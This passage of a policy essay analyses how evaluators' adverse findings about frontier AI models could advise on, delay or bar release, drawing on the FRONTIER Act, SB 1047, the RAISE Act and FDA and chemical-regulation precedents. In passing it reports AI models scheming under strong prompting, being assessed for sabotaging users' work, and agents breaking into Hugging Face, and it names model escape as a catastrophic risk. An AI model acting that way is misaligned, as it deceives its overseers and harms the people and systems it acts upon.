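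The weakness of such a rule is that a developer could satisfy it by writing only "we considered the finding and believe our safeguards are adequate." A drafter could require the developer to answer each recommendation separately and to publish the answers a week or two before the release, so that critics have time to respond. The developer could still give a bad reason, but it would have to do so publicly, over an executive's signature, and the evaluator would be free to reply.

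Those reasons might matter again in court. Someone who sues a developer for negligence usually has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and an evaluator's report predicting it would be strong evidence. In many states, a jury can also award punitive damages against a defendant who knowingly disregarded a serious danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. For example, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

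Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst harms. No AI company could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and the threat of a judgment stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns. A plaintiff would also have to trace the attack to a particular model. And because a warning in a company's files could help plaintiffs, its lawyers may advise it to ask its evaluators fewer questions. A law requiring testing would remove much of that temptation.

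Insurers can react sooner than courts. Before covering a developer, an insurer can ask to see every adverse finding, then raise the premium or exclude the danger from the policy. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to care how far the losses from a disaster exceed that sum. A buyer such as a bank has a simpler response to an alarming report, which is to choose another model. If enough customers do the same, the developer will delay or repair the product without being ordered to.

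### How the US drug regulator treats its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices, but it may reject their advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) used public records to compare the votes at 376 meetings with the agency's final decisions. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided.

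On these figures, the FDA overrode a committee's warning at only 5 or 6% of the meetings. That percentage makes the advice look more influential than it was, because it includes all the meetings at which the committee had no objection to override. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied drug decisions from 2010 to 2021 and separated favourable votes from unfavourable ones. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs its advisers supported and about a third of those they opposed.

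In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee reviewed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. None of its 11 members accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members resigned. Then Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug. The committee's vote didn't prevent approval, but a large buyer that shared its doubts limited the drug's sales. Medicare had reviewed the evidence for itself, so its decision can't be attributed entirely to the committee.

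The comparison probably makes advice to AI developers look too effective. The FDA does not profit from the drugs it approves, and when it departed from its committees' advice, it mostly made things harder for the manufacturer. An AI company deciding whether to release its own model has a financial incentive to release it. The committees also vote in public on a written question, whereas Apollo had to advise on an unfinished model without knowing what protections it would be released with.

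### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Nobody would be able to take back the methods once the journals published them, just as nobody can take back model weights once they are published.

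That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Neither the panel nor the government could force the journals to comply. The editors still held the papers, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

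Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. In late March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and new information from the authors, and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

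Non-binding advice thus contributed to a delay of roughly six months, during which scientists and officials gathered more evidence and many of them changed their minds. This is the best case for an advisory design, but it helped that publication depended on two journals with reputations to protect and that US government money had supported the research. A developer can publish weights on its own website without an editor's approval.

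The Dutch government also used a legal power, insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad under European rules on goods and technology with military uses. He applied under protest in April 2012 and quickly received one. Erasmus then went to court to argue that the rules exempted basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed the licence. By then both papers had been public for three years. The advice had delayed publication more than the licence requirement had, but Erasmus could challenge only the requirement in court.

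### Correcting advice, and suing over it

An advisory design places almost no burden of proof on the developer. At most, the developer must give reasons, and it may still release the model if they are unconvincing. The evaluator doesn't have to prove anything either, so a careless finding can hurt the developer's sales without being tested in a hearing. The developer therefore needs some way to respond.

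The easiest thing for an advisory finding to achieve is factual correction before publication. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and published both reviews with an appendix explaining the differences. Publishing both, rather than quietly revising one, lets readers see what changed. A correction need not soften the verdict. In a similar exercise on automated research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before fully automating it.

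A developer could also ask for a second evaluator, but somebody else should choose the evaluator because the developer might keep asking until it finds a friendly one. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Finally, the developer can publish a reply beside the finding, as Anthropic did with Apollo's.

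Courts offer much less. Apollo is a private evaluator, so a developer suing it would need an ordinary claim such as defamation or breach of contract. Courts usually can't review a government evaluator's advice because it isn't a final agency action. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency published a report that classified second-hand tobacco smoke as a known cause of cancer. Tobacco companies and growers sued, and a trial judge threw out much of the report. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2002, holding that the report had no direct legal consequences, even if it persuaded many employers and cities to restrict smoking. A developer that sued over a government finding that its model was dangerous would probably lose for the same reason.

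In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court explained when courts can review an agency's advice. The federal Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that an irrigation project threatened two rare species of fish, and proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs. It sent its opinion to the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project and could formally reject the opinion. Ranchers who wanted the water sued, and the government replied that the opinion was only advice.

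The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making and must either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The opinion met both conditions. The law protected the Bureau from penalties for harming the fish if it followed the opinion, but its staff risked those penalties if it did not. The Court therefore recognised that the opinion had a "virtually determinative effect", whatever its formal status.

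Drafters of an AI law could easily create the same situation by accident. If a statute made developers with clean test results immune from certain lawsuits, an adverse finding would take away a legal protection, and a court might well review it. The Supreme Court allowed a similar challenge in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), where a peat-mining company disputed a formal ruling that its land contained protected waters. The Court did so largely because a ruling in the company's favour would have shielded it from government enforcement for five years. A legislature that wants fast, unreviewable advice should attach no legal benefit or penalty to it. If it wants the advice to have legal effects, it should expect lawsuits and give the evaluator time to build a record.

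### When an official's request becomes a threat

Officials can turn advice into an order by threatening to punish those who ignore it, even if the statute stays the same. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it after a school shooting. According to its complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten those others with government punishment to suppress the group's speech.

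Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. A plaintiff who wins may still receive little compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

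The launch of GPT-5.6 shows how hard these lines are to apply. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found flaws in two web browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

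After the limited launch on June 26, the government's evaluator tested the model further. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a wide launch, which followed two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." Critics quoted in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) saw this as an informal licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal.

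If the White House official was right, OpenAI followed advice and waited 13 days. But two days before the limited launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic that month. A lawsuit modelled on *Vullo* would still have been weak, because no threat is on the public record and a court would first have to accept that restricting the model suppressed speech. OpenAI also had good reason to wait rather than sue a government whose goodwill it would need for its next model.

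A formal advisory law could reduce this ambiguity by requiring officials to put any request to a developer in writing, along with the finding behind it and a statement that refusal carries no penalty. Companies might still feel pressure, but an official who threatened them by phone would be breaking a clear rule.

### Model M under an advisory design

Model M's developer disputes the evaluator's warning about biological weapons and has 30 days until the planned release. It can send corrections in the first week and ask for a second evaluator. The gpt-oss reviewers worked to a similar timetable, so a month should be enough for another team to check the method, though perhaps not to repeat slow laboratory work. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer would also have to publish its answer before the release. The developer could then put the weights online on day 30 even if the second evaluator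 agreed with the first.

An advisory finding has no legal consequences, so the developer can't easily get a court to overturn it, and a worried member of the public can't easily get one to enforce it. It might still lead an insurer to withdraw cover or cloud companies to decline to host the model. Customers have less influence than they had over aducanumab, because the developer loses no sales when people choose not to download free weights. Some people who read the warning may want the capability it describes, so the evaluator should publish its conclusion but leave out the details, as the biosecurity board first proposed for the bird flu papers.

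A mistake would also be harder to correct than with Claude Opus 4. When Apollo found that the released version still schemed under strong prompting, Anthropic was running the model on its own servers and could have retrained or withdrawn it. The developer of Model M would have to find and fix any problem before day 30. It might well postpone the release voluntarily if it trusted the evaluator, but it disputes the finding, so under this design it will probably publish on schedule.

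## How does a finding delay release until the danger is reduced?

A design that delays release needs a suspension after an adverse finding and a rule for ending that suspension. The most detailed American attempt at both is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on July 23, and it had gone no further by September 9. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under the bill, only an "imminent catastrophic risk" could lead to a suspension, so most adverse findings would not delay release.

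### The ordinary finding

The Commerce Department would license private evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Each "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safety framework and mitigations are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months. The evaluator would assess the company's practices but not approve each launch, so a developer could finish and release a model between reports.

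If a report identifies a serious weakness and recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it has done or intends to do about it. The evaluator then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. By day 30 the developer must send Commerce the opinion and a summary of the findings, and must publish the evaluator's report with sensitive passages removed. If a new capability later undermines a favourable report, the evaluator has seven days to report this, and a similar exchange follows, with a week for each reply.

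The developer may release the model at any point in this exchange. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing the evaluator access, failing to answer it or misleading Commerce, but not for rejecting the advice. A developer could reply on day 14 that it plans to do nothing, receive a damning opinion on day 21 and release the model on day 22. Commerce could perhaps close this gap, since the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory but doesn't specify what they must contain.

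ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that this lets companies with a strong incentive to release weigh the trade-offs and make the first release decision. That fairly describes the ordinary procedure, which amounts to a comply-or-explain rule between the company and a licensed professional. ARI credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment, but points out that the market for evaluators will take years to set up, while the bill would override some state laws immediately.

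Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the arrangement. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas evaluators can change their methods as models change, and Commerce can concentrate on emergencies. He expects competition to reward evaluators who are quick and competent. Because developers choose their evaluators, it could also reward leniency. The bill's main protection against this is that an evaluator loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate fix. This gives evaluators a good reason to report failures in writing.

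### What counts as an emergency

If the evaluator determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral, and against smaller companies, if the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping its developer's or user's control. A catastrophic risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

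Model M's evaluator found that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so the finding fits the first category if that help is "not publicly available". The bill excludes publicly accessible information only when people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or website. On that reading, the developer could not excuse Model M by showing that another open model already gives the same help, even though this would make the risk added by Model M much smaller.

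The threshold for action is far higher than the threshold for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that three of the four events a developer must report as a "critical safety incident" require no harm, while the government can act only on very large risks. The essay treats this as a limitation, but it lets officials learn from small failures without giving them a reason to suspend a model after each one. The cases in between are harder. If a model might help a competent criminal kill 20 people, Commerce could read about it but could not act under this section.

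Evaluators may also hesitate to make referrals. The bill protects them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, but it doesn't appear to protect them from being sued by a developer that loses a launch because of a mistaken referral. Their contracts could add that protection, but they would have to negotiate it with the developer.

### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination that the risk exists but no prior technical assessment. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to correct the problem, though the bill sets no minimum time for these steps. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to correct the problem promptly after issuing the order.

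A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It may restrict the whole release or only part of it, for example by allowing vetted researchers access. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on. It also has the burden of showing that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges the objection to it. The hearing will probably help the developer more in getting the evidence than in getting the order reversed.

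A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, Commerce must first apply them to the model. This creates an awkward incentive not to publish methods, because publishing them can add a step before a final order. The order expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

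Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent risk. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the stated criteria or the risk has otherwise passed.

Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. A developer can't publish first and argue later that the final order was unlawful, because the bill bars that defence in enforcement cases. The order also covers modified copies and some models trained on the original, which matters most once the weights are public.

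### Model M's calendar

Suppose Model M's developer is large enough to need an evaluator. The evaluator reports 30 days before the planned publication and refers the matter to Commerce three days later. The Secretary gives the developer a week to fix the problem, isn't satisfied, and serves a provisional order. The table below counts from the day the order is served, day 0. The developer had planned to publish on day 20.

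No court can review the merits of a provisional order until a final order replaces it. The Secretary can issue the final order only after deciding the developer's hearing request, or after the ten days for requesting a hearing have passed. The table assumes that the Secretary uses the full 30 days to decide.

| | Hearing sought on day 0 | Hearing sought on day 10 | No hearing sought |
|---|---|---|---|
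| Secretary's decision due | Day 30 | Day 40 | None needed |
| Earliest final order, and so earliest court review of the merits | Day 30 | Day 40 | Day 11 |
| Provisional order lapses if there is no final order | Day 37 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Expiry of a final order issued on the earliest day | Day 120 | Day 130 | Day 101 |

In the first case, the provisional order lapses on day 37 because it can last at most seven days after the hearing decision. If the Secretary decided faster, the court date would come sooner. The developer can't force a faster decision, so if it wants a hearing, the best it can do is ask for one on the day the order arrives.

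Skipping the hearing might not save the developer time, because the Secretary could wait until shortly before day 45 to issue the final order. The developer would also give up its chance to see Commerce's evidence and make Commerce carry the burden of proof. A judge might later ask why it never raised its objections with the department.

If the Secretary misses the deadline for deciding the hearing, the provisional order stays in force, and a late decision can still lead to a final order. But if there is no decision by day 45, the provisional order lapses, no final order can follow, and the developer may publish. This cut-off protects the developer from an endless wait, but it also means that Model M could be released because Commerce was slow to decide.

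The bill lets a lawsuit start earlier if the claim is that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer who claims that the evaluator used a bad test has to wait.

### What a judge would decide

Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for a ruling, so a 90-day order might well expire before the judge rules. If the Secretary renewed the order, the renewal would count as a new final order, which the developer could also challenge.

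The judge may overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The car safety regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it concluded that drivers would detach the belts. The Court held that the regulator should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency loses if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

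A court could throw out the order against Model M if Commerce had never considered the developer's criticism of the biological tests. If Commerce had considered it and given a sensible reason for trusting the evaluator, the order would probably stand, even if the judge found the developer's experts slightly more convincing. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A prediction about what strangers will do with a new AI model fits that description well.

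The judge would defer less to the agency on what the statute means. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still consider the agency's view and must respect any discretion that Congress gave it.

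The developer of Model M would therefore do well to dispute the meaning of "impending". It could argue that the risk is not impending because an attacker who downloaded the weights would still need months to make a weapon. Commerce would reply that the risk begins when the weights go online, even if the attack comes later. A court would interpret the word without deferring to the Secretary, and its interpretation could decide the case.

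Filing suit doesn't suspend the order, and a stay would be difficult to get. Judges can ordinarily grant a stay to someone who will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime, but the bill allows one only if the court "determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, the bill requires the developer to win the argument before it can get interim relief. This rule suits open-weight models, but it also applies to models on a company's own servers, where a mistaken stay would do much less damage.

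### Would the bill have changed what happened to Anthropic?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The June 2026 export-control order showed that officials can use a law written for another purpose to take a model offline, and this clause addresses that problem.

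Under the bill, Anthropic would have been entitled to Commerce's evidence and a written statement of what would end the order. It could also have argued in court that weaker models reproduced the same exploit, an issue the export-control statute excludes from ordinary judicial review. But it would probably not have reached a court on the merits, because the June order lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45. A Secretary could suspend a model for several weeks and withdraw the order before the court's jurisdiction began, without ever defending the evidence to a judge. During that time, the developer's protection is the hearing inside Commerce and the rule against repeating the order on the same facts.

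The exclusivity clause also applies only if the government imposed the restriction wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited the diversion of technology to a foreign army could argue that export law still applied. The developer would then have to show that this was a pretext, which is hard to do from a letter with no technical details.

King also points out that Commerce could raise the 10²⁶ computing threshold but not lower it, so neither section 8 nor the exclusivity clause would cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Its developer would not be subject to emergency orders under the new law but could still face the old export controls.

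### The Senate's 21 and 45 days

Senators have also proposed giving officials time to examine a model before its release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. Text posted by his office (2026) covers models that perform tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health, or that someone could modify to perform them. Covering modified behavior would matter for Model M, whose developer might otherwise rely on how the model behaves with its safeguards intact.

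The 21-day delay applies regardless of the test result. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, explains that S.5061 would neither require government approval nor compel mitigations. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports fines of at least $100,000 a day for a developer that fails to comply while its model remains available. A developer could thus be fined heavily for releasing a harmless model without giving access, but not for releasing a dangerous one after 21 days of cooperation.

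Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, extends the access period to 45 days. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 29 and that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The effect of an adverse finding depends on whether the bill also gives officials the power to act on it. If the bill follows S.5061, the developer could still release the model on day 45 after an alarming report on day 44. Officials would have had time to warn hospitals, patch software or seek an order under another law.

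In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would go further by letting the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A coalition letter posted by ARI (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

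### Thirty days to stop a drug trial

The FDA has used a delay rule of this kind for decades. Before a company gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the agency the results of its laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives this application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold.

If the FDA does nothing in those 30 days, the trial can go ahead. Once the FDA imposes a hold, the trial can't proceed until the agency lifts it. The company must answer each of the agency's objections, and the FDA then has 30 days to respond, but the hold remains even if the FDA misses that deadline. This combination is sensible because the agency has to look at every application quickly but doesn't have to settle a dispute about a dangerous one by a fixed date.

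The FDA can impose a hold because a trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or because the application contains too little information to assess the risk. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent to the second ground. The Secretary would need evidence that Model M was dangerous, and could not suspend it merely because its developer had tested it badly. A company that does fewer tests may therefore be harder to stop.

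Holds are uncommon. Lapteva and Pariser found in *Investigational New Drug applications* (2016) that the FDA had placed about 9% of one year's new applications on hold. The length of holds varies widely. In 2008 the FDA stopped the biotechnology company Geron from starting the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, and took about eight months to clear it. The FDA imposed another hold in August 2009, after cysts appeared in treated animals. Geron developed new quality tests, ran another animal study and got permission to proceed in July 2010.

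Juno Therapeutics had a much shorter wait. In July 2016 the FDA halted a trial of its leukaemia treatment, JCAR015, after three patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had recently added to the treatment, and proposed to continue without it. The FDA lifted the hold within a week. Two more patients developed fatal brain swelling that November, and Juno abandoned the treatment the following March. Removing the drug was a clear and plausible mitigation, but Juno's explanation for the deaths was wrong or at least incomplete.

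A trial gives the FDA further chances to correct such a mistake. Doctors treat a limited number of patients, watch them and report serious reactions, and the agency can stop the trial again. A company can do something similar by releasing a model to a few partners first. Publishing the model's weights skips this stage, because it makes the model available to everyone on the first day.

### What happened when Congress reversed the default for chemicals

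The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The EPA could extend its review to 180 days. If it took no action by then, production could begin. To impose restrictions while it waited for better data, the agency had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people would make or encounter it in large amounts. If the company objected, the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction.

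Companies didn't have to run a standard set of safety tests first. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. By 2005 the EPA had reviewed roughly 32,000 new chemicals and taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500. It isn't clear from these figures how many of the rest were dangerous, but the agency usually had to decide with very little evidence, under a time limit that favoured the manufacturer.

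Congress reversed the default in June 2016, and a company now may not start production until the EPA has ruled on the chemical's risk. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the information is insufficient, or the chemical may be dangerous, the EPA must issue an order with whatever restrictions are necessary, such as protective equipment for workers or limits on releases into water. The review period is still 90 days, but if the agency misses the deadline, the chemical stays off the market and the agency only has to refund the company's fee.

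The backlog grew quickly, and by January 2017 the EPA had more than 600 new chemicals under review, about twice the usual number. That August it announced it had cleared the excess, but the delays returned. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically finished less than 10% of reviews within 90 days, and attributed the missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning. In May 2025 the EPA counted more than 500 new chemicals whose reviews had exceeded the legal time limit.

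Reversing the default meant that manufacturers, rather than the public, bore the consequences when the agency was understaffed. It did not make the agency any better at assessing chemicals, and it may have increased the pressure to approve them, since companies complain much more about delays than people do about exposures they might never learn of. In 2021 four EPA scientists alleged that managers had pressed staff to play down the hazards of new chemicals. So a default that blocks release stops unreviewed chemicals from reaching the market, but it doesn't guarantee a careful review.

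The FRONTIER Act resembles the chemical law before 2016, because a model may be released unless the government acts. It is more permissive in one respect, since chemical manufacturers had to give 90 days' notice, but a frontier developer could publish its report on a new model on launch day. Unless an evaluator had already given a warning, the Secretary might learn of the model only when the public does.

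### How a delay goes wrong

A suspension needs an exit condition that the developer can meet and an evaluator can check. "Adequate safeguards" is too vague to be such a condition. For Model M, a usable order would name the biological tests, the score that the model must stay below, who will run the tests, and how much effort the testers may spend on undoing the mitigation. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state criteria but doesn't require them to be measurable. A cautious official might prefer vague criteria, since nobody can prove that the developer has met them.

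A precise condition can also be wrong, as the Juno case shows. The FRONTIER Act would compel the Secretary to lift an order once the developer had met its criteria, even if the model was still dangerous. Suppose the order against Model M requires the developer to retrain the model without certain virology papers. The developer does so, but the new version is just as capable because it learned the same facts from other data. The Secretary would have to rescind the order and then justify another provisional order by arguing that the failed mitigation was a materially different fact. It would be safer for the order to end when the model passes a test than when the developer completes a repair.

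Automatic expiry also makes a delay depend on the government's capacity to act in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the government's evaluator, must test models before release but developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. The requirement then constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness. In autumn 2025 a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government for 43 days, almost the full life of such an order. Staff handling an emergency would probably have kept working, but the specialists needed for a hearing might not have. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical capacity, even though the bill gives it no regulatory role, and the best reason to do so is the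 risk that an order will expire before the government can act.

A drafter could reduce the risk by letting a court extend a suspension once, for perhaps 30 days, if the agency showed that it needed more time and had not wasted the original period. This would be more demanding than leaving the law silent, and less likely to create a permanent queue than a rule that blocks release whenever a review is late.

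The remaining risk is that the delay never ends. The bill doesn't limit how many times the Secretary can renew a 90-day final order against Model M. A 45-day provisional order followed by four full final orders would keep the weights offline for 405 days, by which time few people might want them. Each renewal would need a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court, so the agency could not extend the delay just by failing to act. But if nobody can build a mitigation that still works once the weights are published, the finding will be as true on day 405 as it was at the start, and the developer's right to release Model M will depend on a condition that no one knows how to meet.

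## When can a finding bar release altogether?

A law can bar a release in four ways. It can forbid releases above a certain level of risk and let the developer decide first whether its model is below that level. It can give a regulator the power to refuse a release, or the power to order a model off the market. Or it can require the government to persuade a judge to bar the release. The choice matters most when the evidence is disputed, because it determines who has to prove what, and whether the public can get the model while the two sides argue.

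### Letting the developer judge first

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have tested the model, kept a record of the tests, and decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable, without an official reviewing the model before release.

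Under this bill, an adverse finding would have been strong evidence in a lawsuit, but it would not have blocked anything automatically. The state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and for penalties if the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The state would have carried the burden of proof, presumably under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The developer would have needed no special appeal route because no official would have ruled against it, and the judge would have had no agency decision to defer to.

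The bill's weakness was that a developer had until 30 days after release to send the attorney general its first statement of compliance. The state might therefore have learned of a bad test result only after the weights were online, unless an employee reported it sooner.

Anthropic objected to an earlier version for a different reason. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it argued that companies were still working out the best precautions and asked legislators to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". The legislators narrowed the penalties the state could seek before any harm occurred, but kept the ban and the injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. That objection would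 apply equally to a law without a ban.

New York's legislature passed a very similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could sue for an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

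Governor Hochul said she rewrote the act to create a common standard with California, whose SB 53 contains no such ban. AI companies had also lobbied against the original text. Anthropic complained that key definitions were too unclear to comply with, and that a company might not get the chance to correct a deficiency. The complaint about definitions has some merit. Courts often apply phrases like "unreasonable risk" to ladders and car brakes, but usually after an accident, when they can examine what went wrong. An AI developer would have to apply the phrase before anything had happened. Still, New York seems to have dropped the clause mainly to match California's law, and nobody had tested whether it could work.

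### Giving a regulator the power to refuse

Other proposals would let an official overrule the developer before release. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on how such laws would fare in court, calls this "approval regulation", a licensing and certification framework that could prevent the deployment of dangerous models.

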